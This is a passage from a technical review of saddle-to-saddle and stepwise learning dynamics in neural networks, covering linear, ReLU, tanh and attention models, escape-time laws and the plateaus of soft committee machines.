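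t_half = (1/2s) ln((s − w₀)/w₀).

### Two modes in sequence

Suppose the data contain two modes, with s = 1 and s = 0.5, and both start at a strength of 10⁻⁴. According to the formula, the first mode reaches half its final strength at t ≈ 4.6 and the second at t ≈ 8.5.

| Time t | Mode with s = 1 | Mode with s = 0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0007 | 0.619 |
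| 4 | 0.230 | 0.005 | 0.419 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.037 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.408 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.0001 |

Between the two rises, the network is near a second saddle, where it fits the first mode perfectly and the weights of the second are almost zero. In this run the second mode grows before the loss can level off, so the curve has a shoulder instead of a plateau. From a start of 10⁻⁸, the halfway points move to t = 9.2 and t = 17.7, and the loss falls only from 0.125 to 0.119 between t = 11 and t = 14. As in the two-weight network, a smaller initialisation lengthens the plateaus without slowing the drops. Two modes of nearly equal strength would still overlap at any practical initialisation, because the gap between their halfway points grows only as a small multiple of log(1/w₀).

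Practitioners don't start networks in this aligned state, but small random weights move towards it. Near the origin, the equations reduce to da_k/dt = s_k b_k and db_k/dt = s_k a_k. The sum of a_k and b_k grows exponentially while their difference shrinks, so the two vectors become nearly equal well before the mode is strong. The competition term then pushes different modes towards perpendicular directions.

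Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 perpendicular input patterns, each with 1,000 output features that followed a tree-like hierarchy. They trained linear networks from small random weights, and also networks with tanh, a smooth activation function that is nearly linear around zero and flattens out for large inputs. Both kinds followed the logistic curves reasonably well, though competition and the flattening of tanh caused some delay. The tanh result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear map can fit any outputs on 32 perpendicular inputs, so the task never required a nonlinear function. Saxe and colleagues thought the agreement was "likely to be problem dependent" and did not expect it to last once a network enters its nonlinear range.

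### Depth and the first escape

With more layers, each mode becomes a longer chain of weights. If all D weights in the chain equal w, then

dw/dt = w^(D−1)(s − w^D).

The factor w^(D−1) is the product of the other weights, which pass the learning signal on. With two weights, the growth is proportional to the weight itself and therefore exponential. With three or more, the growth starts much more slowly. The following times are for s = 1, leaving out w^D, which is tiny at this stage:

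| Weights in the chain | Time from 0.01 to 0.1 | Time from 0.001 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) derives the same law for full matrices with random initial weights of scale ε. The first escape takes time of order log(1/ε) with two layers, and of order ε^−(L−2) with L layers when L is greater than two. The times differ because the two-layer loss surface curves downwards at the origin in some direction, while the surface for deeper networks is flatter there, with the first L − 1 derivatives of the loss all vanishing.

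Depth causes a long plateau only if many of the layers start small. Saxe and colleagues found that even very deep linear networks take only a limited time longer to train than shallow ones. When they trained networks with up to 100 layers on MNIST, the number of steps levelled off as depth grew. Their result differs from that of Jacot and colleagues because they started every network with the same product of weights, 0.001. In a chain of 99 equal weights, that makes each weight about 0.93. Jacot and colleagues instead fix the scale of each weight, so the product shrinks rapidly with depth.

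Jacot and colleagues also show that if one mode is stronger than all the others, the network leaves the saddle at the origin along a path on which every weight matrix has rank one. Such a matrix responds to only one input direction and produces output in only one direction, so the network behaves as if each hidden layer had one neuron. The theorem guarantees this with probability one for networks with up to three layers, but only with probability at least one half for deeper ones, because the proof does not rule out training getting stuck.

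After this first escape, the network approaches a saddle at the best rank-one fit. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that training continues through saddles of rank two, three and so on, until the fit is perfect. In one experiment, a four-layer linear network filled in the missing entries of a rank-three matrix, and its loss curve had three plateaus. They lack a general proof because the network might approach the second saddle from an unlucky direction, and because the loss surface there is shaped differently than at the origin.

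The effect of width on the plateaus depends on how the initial weights scale with it. Jacot and colleagues set the variance of the initial weights to width^(−γ). When γ is below one, wide networks are in the lazy regime and the plateaus disappear as width grows. When γ is one, the plateaus stay roughly the same length, and when γ is above one, they get longer. The regime also affects the solution. When the task was to recover a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries, lazy networks did no better than predicting zero for every entry, while networks with small initial weights recovered the matrix almost perfectly.

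### Smooth activation functions

The exact solution relies on a conserved quantity, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers. Rawal and DeWeese start by measuring how far an activation function σ breaks this law. Imagine multiplying the weights of one layer by a factor slightly above one, or instead doing the same to the next layer. In a linear network, the two changes have the same effect on the output, so gradient flow changes both squared sizes at the same rate. With σ between the layers, the first change scales the input of σ and the second scales its output. The effects then differ by

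φ(z) = zσ′(z) − σ(z),

which Rawal and DeWeese call the homogeneity defect. It is zero for a linear network. For tanh it is about −(2/3)z³ near zero, so at z = 0.1 it is less than 1% of the activation's output, while at z = 1 it is about 45%. Most of the proof goes into showing that the resulting error stays small until the network has escaped.

Near the saddle, the whole network is also nearly linear in its input, so it can pick up only the linear part of the target. For a network with a single output, the average of yx over the data summarises this part, where y is the desired output. Its length is Γ = |E[yx]|. Suppose the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. The weights of the small layers then grow together, roughly as

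dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1),

where κ is the contribution of the ordinary layers, which hardly move during this stage. This is the linear chain again, with r in place of the total depth. The escape time therefore follows the same laws in ε, log(1/ε) when r = 2 and ε^−(r−2) when r is three or more, each multiplied by 1/Γ. When r = 1, it is of order 1/Γ, however small ε is.

With a single small layer there is no long plateau, because the layers that pass the learning signal to it are all of ordinary size. With four small layers (r = 4), starting them ten times smaller makes the plateau about a hundred times longer, whether the network has five layers or fifty. The theorem covers smooth activation functions that pass through the origin with a positive slope, including tanh and the GELU and SiLU functions common in language models. It does not give the constant factor in each law, which depends on the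 architecture and on the ordinary-sized layers.

The laws fail if E[yx] is zero. With independent Gaussian inputs, for example, the target y = x₁x₂ has no linear part, so a network near the saddle receives no signal at this order. Any escape then depends on higher-order terms and follows a different law. E[yx] can also vanish by cancellation, because the contributions of the target's features add as vectors. If the inputs are white, escape takes about 1.4 times as long with two equally strong features at right angles as with two that point the same way. At 120° it takes twice as long, and the predicted time grows without limit as the features approach opposite directions.

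Rawal and DeWeese tested both parts of the law. For each r from one to six, they fitted the constant at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched the measured times. When they rotated two features towards cancelling each other, the escape slowed as predicted. Across 18 settings, predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while predictions from measures that ignored the angles between features were off by 38% to 49%.

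The experiments on real data used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with artificial targets and with targets made from the class labels. With its constant fitted to a single MNIST setting, the law also predicted escape times on CIFAR-10, and its predictions held for gradient descent with finite steps and with small random batches. I would normally be cautious about a law with a free constant, but the researchers changed the initialisation, the target and the data separately, and the escape time changed as predicted each time.

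The set-up is still artificial in one respect, since standard initialisations do not divide a network into a few very small layers and many ordinary ones.

The loss also may not drop visibly when the network leaves the saddle, because at this stage the network can remove at most the share of the loss from the linear part of the target. If that share is 10%, the loss stays close to its plateau after the escape, and the theory does not predict when the network learns the rest.

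### Several features, one output

The linear network with two modes learned them one after the other. In Rawal and DeWeese's single-output networks, the overlaps with all the target's features instead grow together, in proportions that the target and the input correlations fix in advance. In experiments, they could predict the growth of the second and third overlaps from the first without fitting anything else.

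A linear network with one output would also leave the origin only once, so the absence of stages can't be attributed to the activation functions. A linear network learns in stages because C_yx has several singular values, which requires several outputs. With one output, C_yx is a single row and has only one singular value. For example, let the target be y = 2σ(v₁·x) + σ(v₂·x), with white Gaussian inputs and perpendicular unit vectors v₁ and v₂. Then E[yx] points along 2v₁ + v₂, and the network learns this one direction, whose overlaps with v₁ and v₂ are in the ratio two to one. If the two features were separate outputs, C_yx would have two singular values, one twice the other, and a linear network would learn them one after the other.

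Rawal and DeWeese make this comparison themselves, and leave open the case of deep nonlinear networks with several outputs. Their result also covers only the first escape, so the parts of the features that no linear function can capture may still cause later plateaus, one feature at a time.

### ReLU networks that train like linear ones

ReLU has no homogeneity defect, so the conservation law holds exactly. But the theory for smooth functions does not apply to ReLU, because it has a kink at zero and does not become closer to linear as the weights shrink. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, found conditions under which a ReLU network without biases still trains like a linear one. Biases are the constants that most networks add to each neuron's sum before the activation function.

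Their main result concerns two-layer networks with one output and small initial weights. The data must be symmetric, meaning that x and −x are equally common and their targets are negatives of each other. A ReLU neuron is active on only half of such data. The product yx of target and input is the same for x and −x, so the neuron receives exactly half the learning signal of a linear neuron. The ReLU network therefore learns the same sequence of functions as the linear network, but at half the speed and with weights √2 times as large. A mode that reaches half strength at t ≈ 4.6 in the linear network does so at t ≈ 9.2 in the ReLU network.

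The proof assumes that the weights already have rank one and that positive and negative output weights balance. Random initial weights meet these conditions only approximately, but in simulations the rescaled weights of the two networks still differed by less than 0.3%, so the prediction is faithful even at the level of the weights.

However, the ReLU network in this comparison is also a simplified model. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, a two-layer network without biases always computes a linear function plus an even function (one with the same value at x and −x), so the only odd functions it can represent are linear. If the target is odd but nonlinear, the network converges to the best linear fit and the loss never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that one published data augmentation method, which creates this symmetry, can prevent a network from learning a task it might have learned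 from the original examples.

On some other datasets, the ReLU network behaves like several linear networks at once. With two perpendicular inputs, its neurons split into two groups, and each group trains like a linear network given only one of the inputs. On a version of XOR, a task that no linear function can solve, the timing and size of the drops in loss matched those of four linear networks, each trained on one data point, even though the ReLU network learned a nonlinear function.

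ReLU networks with a single output learn in several steps, which differs from the first escape in Rawal and DeWeese's theory. Near the saddle, smooth neurons respond almost linearly to every input, so they all receive the same signal. ReLU neurons that point in different directions respond to different inputs from the start, so they can form separate groups.

Restoring the biases allows the network to represent more functions, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend including them to study nonlinear behaviour. But *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* shows experimentally that biases also make ReLU networks train more like linear models. On nonlinear tasks, including image classification, this similarity appears early in training and then fades.

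The linear model needs biases too, because without them it can mispredict the first stage of training even when the full network is behaving almost linearly. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) solves linear networks with biases in the input layer. Their early training differs clearly from that of plain linear networks because they first move towards the best constant output, which ignores the input.

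### Low-rank escape in deep ReLU networks

The equivalence with linear networks doesn't extend beyond two layers. Deeper ReLU networks without biases can represent some nonlinear odd functions, and Zhang and colleagues found that these networks learn such functions. Even when the target was linear, the middle layers had rank two, whereas a linear network's would have rank one. ReLU passes on only positive numbers, so the network needs one path for positive values and another for negative ones.

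Bantzis and colleagues study the first escape in deep ReLU networks more generally. Near the origin, multiplying all the weights by a factor c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is the number of layers, so they can treat the direction of the weights separately from their overall size. If the initial weights are small enough, the direction settles first, and the size then grows at a rate that depends on that direction. As in linear networks, the growth is exponential with two layers and follows a power law with more.

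In the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are provably close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the second-largest singular value is smaller than the largest by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). ReLU also has less effect as depth increases, because its inputs in the deeper layers are almost all positive.

The theorem's constants are large, though, so if the escape speed is half its theoretical upper limit, the bound is uninformative until about layer 450. The evidence for networks of ordinary depth is therefore experimental. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights and saw two saddles. After the first escape, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second emerged towards the end of training. They conjecture that a suitable measure of rank increases from saddle to saddle, as in linear networks. But the plateaus were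 more distinct with six layers than with four, which suggests that ReLU networks need depth as well as small initial weights to show clear stages.

The early layers can have a higher rank. In one small example, eight points are spaced evenly around a circle, with labels alternating between +1 and −1. In a three-layer ReLU network, the best escape direction with rank one in every layer has a speed of about 0.414, but a direction with a rank-two first layer reaches 0.5. In experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

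For these eight points, E[yx] is exactly zero, so a linear network would stay at the origin. The escape law for smooth activation functions also does not apply. The ReLU network still escapes, because the kink in ReLU makes the network sensitive to nonlinear structure however small the weights are.

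## Conditions for stepwise learning across architectures

A network that escapes the saddle at the origin does not always reach a second one. It may simply keep improving until it fits the data. In their work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics across architectures, Zhang and colleagues ask when training moves on to another saddle, and why the solutions along the way become more complex. They consider any layer whose output is a sum over interchangeable units:

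f(x) = g_out(Σᵢ φ(g_in(x); uᵢ)vᵢ).

Here uᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, vᵢ holds its outgoing weights, and φ is the function the unit computes. The earlier layers are g_in and the later ones are g_out. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter slid across an image) or an attention head. A solution counts as simple if the same architecture could express it with few units.

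### Small networks inside large ones

Suppose a network with two neurons has trained until its gradient is zero. We then add a third neuron with the same incoming weights as one of the old neurons, and divide that old neuron's output weights between the two. The network's output stays the same. The gradients for both neurons are multiples of the old ones, so they are also zero. The wider network is therefore at a fixed point too, even if the narrow network fitted the data badly. Zhang and colleagues call this an embedded fixed point. It is usually a saddle, although it can be a local minimum.

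A similar argument shows that a wide network can train exactly like a narrow one. Two neurons with equal weights receive equal gradients, so gradient flow keeps them equal. These weight settings form an invariant manifold, a surface that training never leaves once on it. On this surface, the network can compute only what a network with one fewer neuron could. Each further relation of this kind removes another neuron, and the number that remains is the effective width.

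Copying a unit works in every architecture. Some types of unit also allow other relations:

| Property of the units | Relation that gradient flow preserves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None required | Two units have equal weights | Any network |
| Some incoming weights give zero output for every input | A unit stays switched off | Quadratic networks, linear attention |
| Scaling the incoming weights scales the output | Two units have proportional weights | ReLU networks (positive factors only) |
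| The output is linear in the incoming weights | One unit is a weighted sum of others | Linear networks |

Fukumizu and Amari found the fixed points in the first two rows in 2000, for fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues added the other two and proved that all four hold for any training data, including for layers inside deep networks. The addition matters because the saddles their networks visited during training belonged to the last three rows.

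The table also suggests a difficulty for ordinary transformers. A softmax head still averages over every position when all its key and query weights are zero, so zero weights do not switch it off. The softmax also prevents the head's output from being linear in these weights or scaling with them, which leaves only one of the four relations, equality between heads.

### How training finds the manifolds

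A chosen push away from a saddle can break a single relation among the units. The weights then lie on a manifold with one more effective unit, and gradient flow keeps them there until they settle at another embedded fixed point. But practitioners start training from random weights, which break all the relations at once. For two-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why the weights can still end up close to such a manifold.

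The first applies when the units are linear in their incoming weights, and it depends on the data. Near the origin, the weights along each mode k grow like e^(s_k t), where s_k is the mode's singular value. If the weights start at scale ε, those along the second-strongest mode are still only about ε^(1−s₂/s₁) when those along the strongest reach a size of about one. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and s₂ is half of s₁, this is 0.001, and the weights are very nearly rank one. If s₂ is 90% of s₁, it is about 0.25, and the modes overlap. When the weights have rank one, all the neurons are proportional to one another, and linear units preserve this relation. If several modes share the largest singular value, the network learns them together and skips the saddles in between.

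In linear attention, a head's output contains the product of its key and query weights, the two sets of weights that determine how strongly one position attends to another. The units are therefore quadratic in their incoming weights, and their random starting values decide which one gets ahead. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dv/dt = v², whose solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

Suppose two quadratic units start at 0.010 and 0.009. When the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second is only at 0.08. If both had started ten times smaller, the second would be at 0.009 when the first reached 1. Under exponential growth, the second would have reached 0.9 in both cases. With quadratic units, one unit therefore becomes large while the others are still near zero, and the network again behaves as if it had a single unit.

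In the conference version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues associate data-induced stages with low-rank weights and initialisation-induced stages with sparse weights. Every neuron in a linear network contributes to each mode, whereas each new component in linear attention belongs mainly to one head, so the unused heads should be easier to remove.

The proofs cover less than the simulations. The theorem for linear units applies to the approximate equations near the origin, and the one for quadratic units also assumes a single output and a symmetric data matrix with eigenvalues of both signs. The argument that training then follows the manifold to the next saddle is heuristic, because nobody has worked out how close to the manifold the weights must be. According to Zhang and colleagues, the whole course of training has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its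 own pair of weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) also lists formal results for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular datasets, but describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

### Two conditions, and networks that break them

This account gives two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The path away from each saddle must stay close to a manifold with only a few more effective units. Training must also start near a manifold with fewer effective units than the task requires.

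Networks with tanh neurons can break the first condition. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so small weights grow towards rank one, just as in a linear network. But doubling the input to tanh does not double its output, so the neurons' weights do not stay proportional to each other once they are large. Tanh networks have a manifold on which some units are switched off, but the early growth leads away from it because all the neurons grow together. After the first drop in loss, nothing guides the weights to a saddle with one effective unit, and the theory no longer predicts what happens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

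With the activation function z·tanh(z), which is approximately quadratic near zero, one unit instead grew ahead of the others, and the network passed through a clear intermediate plateau. Stepwise learning therefore depends on whether the early growth produces a relation that the full activation function preserves.

Large random weights break the second condition because they are almost certain to be far from every manifold with a low effective width, so the stages disappear. Training also has no intermediate stages if a single unit is enough for the task, as in linear networks with one output or linear attention with merged key and query weights.

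Zhang and colleagues found that learning in stages does not require small initial weights. They started a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, which placed it close to a manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, and then went through plateaus and sigmoid-shaped drops. When the starting rank was exactly what the task needed, the loss fell exponentially throughout training, although the network ended with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning. An exponential loss curve is therefore not enough to show that a network is in the lazy regime.

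### Effects of width, data and depth

The two mechanisms have different causes, so they should respond differently to the same change. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a linear network and on linear attention, using data with three modes whose strengths followed a power law.

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Almost no effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Modes closer in strength | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
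| Modes equally strong | Only the initial plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

In linear attention, adding heads makes the gaps between neighbouring starting values smaller, so the next head lags less. In a linear network, the neurons grow along the same modes at the same rates however many there are. The results are good evidence for the two mechanisms, since a general tendency to learn simple functions first would not predict this difference. But both networks are simplified models, so the experiment does not show which mechanism, if either, operates in a full transformer.

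Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. Each time the loss dropped, another singular value grew in the first layer. The middle plateau was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. For the linear network, the singular value that governs this plateau was 3.90 for 0 and 1 and 1.38 for 3 and 5, and the durations roughly matched these values. The networks trained on small random batches of real images, so the stages do not depend on exact gradient flow or artificial data. However, the initial weights had a standard deviation of one millionth, tens of thousands of times smaller than common initialisations for a layer of this size.

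The analysis of the dynamics does not extend beyond two layers. In simulations, deeper linear, ReLU and convolutional networks also learned in stages when started from small weights, as did a small linear transformer. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each layer follows the mechanism for its own type of unit. They also trained four-layer networks with skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers. All of these learned in stages, and faster when the connection skipped more layers. The skipped layers can stay near zero while the others learn, so the network trains like a shallower one and escapes the origin sooner. Residual networks and transformers both have skip connections, so estimates based on their number of layers may overstate how long their plateaus should last.

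### A recipe for the order and timing of stages

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this picture into an algorithm for two-layer networks with small initial weights. It divides the neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. At first they are all dormant. Each round then has two steps:

1. The active neurons stay fixed. Every dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error, and grows at a rate set by that correlation, called its utility. The first to reach a size of one becomes active.
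2. The active neurons together reduce the loss until they reach a minimum. This leaves a new error for the dormant neurons to correlate with.

The first step corresponds to a plateau in the loss and the second to a drop, so the algorithm predicts which feature comes next, when it appears and how far the loss falls. A neuron becomes active when its accumulated utility reaches a threshold that depends on its starting size, which gives the logarithmic and power-law waiting times of the escape laws.

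One application is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p. Researchers already knew that trained networks do this with waves of different frequencies, but not why the waves appear. Kunin and colleagues represent each number by a shifted copy of one template vector and use neurons that square their input. In this setting, a neuron's utility is highest when all its weights follow a single frequency, the strongest one in the template. Once a group of neurons has learned that frequency, it no longer contributes to the error, and the network learns the next strongest one.

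In one experiment, p was 20 and the template contained three frequencies with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula predicts that the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The theory also gives a lower bound on each waiting time. For the same starting size, halving a frequency's strength makes this bound eight times as long. The simulated algorithm closely followed real training.

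The usual version of the task encodes each number as a one-hot vector, with a one in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. All frequencies are then equally strong, so strength does not determine which the network learns first. Kunin and colleagues also trained on all possible pairs of numbers, leaving none to test for a delay in generalisation. Their result explains how the waves can emerge in stages, but not grokking.

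Their proof that the algorithm matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, in the limit of vanishing initial weights. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture the match, and simulations support it. For these networks they also had to replace the neurons with perpendicular directions that several neurons share because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, directions rather than neurons get ahead of one another. The algorithm accepts any activation function that is zero at the origin, including tanh, for which Zhang and colleagues find no reason to expect a second saddle. Users therefore still have to check whether their network alternates between the algorithm's two steps.

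### Plateaus caused by the structure of the target

In the theories above, plateaus are long because the weights start small or because some modes are weak. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies another cause, which is that the network must learn which few of the d independent input coordinates the target depends on. Even first-layer weights of ordinary size can produce a long plateau, because a random weight vector is only weakly aligned with the relevant coordinates.

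For inputs of +1 and −1, they write the target as a sum of products of coordinates and put the products in the most favourable order. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any product in this order introduces. The target

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

has a leap of one, because each product adds a single coordinate. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ on its own has a leap of four, because the network must find all four coordinates together. For Gaussian inputs the definition is similar, but repeated factors count separately.

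Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps, or about d steps when L is one, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d = 100, the four-term target would take about a hundred steps and the single product about a million, leaving out constants. Adding simpler terms therefore makes the target much faster to learn. The simpler terms don't help a method with fixed features, such as a linearised network, which needs at least on the order of d⁴ examples for either target because both contain a product of four coordinates.

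A network of 300 neurons with d = 100 illustrates the stages. The products in its target contain one, five, nine and fourteen coordinates, so the leaps are one, four, four and five. The test error fell in four stages, which took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

The proof covers a narrower case, in which a two-layer network with smooth activation functions trains on Gaussian inputs, using a new example at each step. The algorithm trains the first layer and then the second, and keeps the first-layer weights within bounds. The target is a sum of nested products, each with a leap of at least two. Abbe and colleagues' argument for separate stages applies only when the leaps increase, and it requires changing the step size during training. However, the proof analyzes individual training steps without approximating them by gradient flow.

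Kunin and colleagues predict the loss curve for a given network and dataset. Abbe and colleagues predict only how the waiting times grow with d, but conjecture that the same law holds for a wide range of fully connected networks. If their account is right, larger initial weights alone will not remove the plateau before a large leap.

### Stages in practical networks

Some of the best evidence from standard architectures comes from self-supervised learning, which trains image networks without labels. A common approach is to train the network to give two altered versions of the same picture similar embeddings (output vectors). Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a linearised model of one such method, Barlow Twins, and found that the model learns the embedding one dimension at a time. They saw the same stepwise learning in deep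 residual networks trained with Barlow Twins and with two other methods, SimCLR and VICReg.

A linearised network can learn in steps under the Barlow Twins loss, even though it has no saddles under squared loss. The Barlow Twins loss depends on products of the network's outputs, so it is not convex even when those outputs are linear in the weights. Because the steps in this model come from the loss function, they are not evidence for the mechanisms in Zhang and colleagues' supervised networks.

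Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, found another kind of staircase in an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers. They gradually increased the weight decay and retrained the network at each level. The error jumped at five main points, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. A full network's loss surface can therefore contain a series of simpler solutions separated by saddles. However, the jumps occurred as weight decay increased, not over training time, so ordinary training does not necessarily pass through these solutions in turn.

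In larger networks, the stages may merge. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows how this happens in a linear network. A mode with singular value σ appears at time 1/(2σ), measured in units of log(1/ρ), where ρ is the initial scale. Modes with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.25 therefore appear at times 0.5, 1 and 2, with plateaus in between. A thousand modes with singular values spread between 0.25 and 1 would produce a thousand small drops over the same period. In the high-dimensional limit, the staircase becomes a continuous curve, although each mode still follows the same rule.

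The loss curve can therefore be smooth even when learning is stepwise, and Kunin and colleagues suggest that the smooth scaling laws of large networks may be the sum of many small transitions. This makes the theory harder to refute from the loss alone. A better test would track the quantities that should change one at a time, such as the rank of a weight matrix or the number of active heads.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed the same behaviour and their contributions added up to a sharp transition. A sudden drop in loss therefore does not necessarily mean that a single head has suddenly become active. The review concludes that the link between specialisation among heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is "not yet fully established in realistic transformers".

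## Simplified data and the plateaus it produces

In 1995, long before deep learning became popular, the physicists Saad and Solla solved the training of a two-layer nonlinear network on random Gaussian inputs and found a long plateau partway through. People who trained networks on real data seldom saw such plateaus, although theorists came to regard them as inevitable. The mismatch arose partly because the theory simplified the inputs even more than the network.

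### A student, a teacher and a few overlaps

Each input x consists of N independent Gaussian numbers. The teacher has M neurons with fixed weight vectors B₁ to B_M, and labels the input with the sum of g(B_m·x) over its neurons. The student has K neurons with weight vectors J₁ to J_K, and its output is the sum of g(J_k·x). The activation function g is a form of the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh. All the output weights are fixed at one, so training changes only the vectors J_k. Physicists call this type of network a soft committee machine.

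The input affects the two networks only through the sums J_k·x and B_m·x. When x is Gaussian, these sums are jointly Gaussian too, so their covariances describe them completely. The covariances are the overlaps, or order parameters,

R_km = J_k·B_m and Q_kl = J_k·J_l,

together with the teacher's own overlaps, which are constant. Each training step changes R and Q by amounts that depend on averages over the sums, and for this activation function the averages have exact formulas. For example, any two of the sums, a and b, with covariances C, satisfy

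⟨g(a)g(b)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin(C_ab / √((1 + C_aa)(1 + C_bb))).

The equations for R and Q therefore contain only R and Q, and solving them gives the whole loss curve. ICLR Blogposts compared the solution with students trained in the ordinary way on 784-dimensional Gaussian inputs, matching the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The two agreed closely, with small deviations where the loss fell fastest.

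### Symmetry and specialisation

Suppose both networks have two neurons and the teacher's vectors are perpendicular and of length one. Like other networks with smooth activation functions, the student first learns the linear part of the target, which points along B₁ + B₂. Both student neurons turn in this direction and become nearly identical. The error of two identical neurons is lowest at J₁ = J₂ = 0.41(B₁ + B₂), where the gradient is zero. This is an embedded fixed point of the kind described in the previous section. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (Richert, Worschech and Rosenow, 2021) gives the general values for M teacher neurons, R = 1/√(M(2M − 1)) and Q = 1/(2M − 1).

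Identical neurons receive identical gradients, so the plateau can end only if the neurons differ slightly. The difference grows exponentially until one student neuron matches B₁ and the other B₂, a step known as specialisation. Random vectors in N dimensions overlap by only about 1/√N, so a larger N makes the initial difference smaller and the plateau longer, although the plateau's length grows only logarithmically with N. In the limit of infinite N, where the equations are exact, a random start has no asymmetry and the student never leaves the plateau. Theorists therefore have to add a small asymmetry to the equations.

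This second plateau does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who saw no reason to expect one in tanh networks. The output weights in a soft committee machine are all the same, so the neurons become nearly equal and not just proportional, and tanh preserves equality. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) describe similar plateaus for two tanh neurons with trainable output weights, but consider the causes of plateaus in general still unclear.

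Saad and Solla's student network gets a new example at every step. With a fixed training set, specialisation also involves a phase transition in the strict sense, controlled by the number of examples. According to *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, the transition is second-order (continuous) for two hidden neurons and first-order (discontinuous) for three or more. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) derives a continuous transition for much wider networks, so the order seems to depend on the assumptions as well as the number of neurons.

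Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, tested this equilibrium theory on ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They trained ten neurons with 150 inputs each on 7,500 examples. Training stalled on plateaus whose training and test errors matched the theory when the learning rate was below about 2. However, they did not expect the critical number of examples to carry over to practical training, because in their theory the unspecialised state remains locally stable however much data there is, and which state a training run reaches depends on the algorithm.

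### The missing plateaus

Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, asked why practitioners rarely saw the plateaus that theory predicted. They trained the same network, with two hidden neurons and one output, on Iris (a small dataset of flower measurements), MNIST, and Gaussian noise. A teacher network supplied the labels each time, so the task differed only in its inputs. The loss curve had a conspicuous plateau on Iris but not on MNIST.

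To find out why, they extended Saad and Solla's equations to correlated inputs with covariance matrix Σ. The rate of change of an overlap such as J·ΣB then involves J·Σ²B, whose rate of change involves J·Σ³B, and so on. The chain ends because a covariance matrix with d distinct eigenvalues satisfies a polynomial equation of degree d, so its d-th power is a combination of lower powers. The final equations depend on the inputs only through the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure how much the inputs vary in different directions.

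The plateau depended on both the size and the spread of the eigenvalues. When all the eigenvalues were equal, making them smaller produced a longer but lower plateau. Its length grew faster than training time does in a linear network, where halving the eigenvalues exactly doubles that time. Spreading the eigenvalues out while keeping their mean at one shortened the plateau.

The lower plateau has a simple explanation. Small inputs keep the neurons in the nearly linear part of the activation function, where two identical neurons can do almost everything that two different ones can. The formula for ⟨g(a)g(b)⟩ is enough to calculate what remains. With the two perpendicular teacher neurons from before and independent inputs of variance μ, the plateau lies at a fraction

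1 − 2 arcsin(a/2)/arcsin(a), where a = μ/(1 + μ),

of the loss of a student whose output is always zero. Yoshida and Okada report a mean eigenvalue of about 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST, which gives:

| Input variance μ | Height of the plateau |
|---|---|
| 15.9 (as for Iris) | 20% |
| 1 (standard Gaussian) | 3.5% |
| 0.112 (as for MNIST) | 0.13% |

On an ordinary plot, a student network stuck at 0.13% of its initial loss looks as if it has finished learning. The plateau is also long, because the signal that separates the neurons comes from the curved part of the activation function, which small inputs hardly reach. Yoshida and Okada therefore warn that researchers may be seeing "quite long and low plateaus" on MNIST without recognising them.

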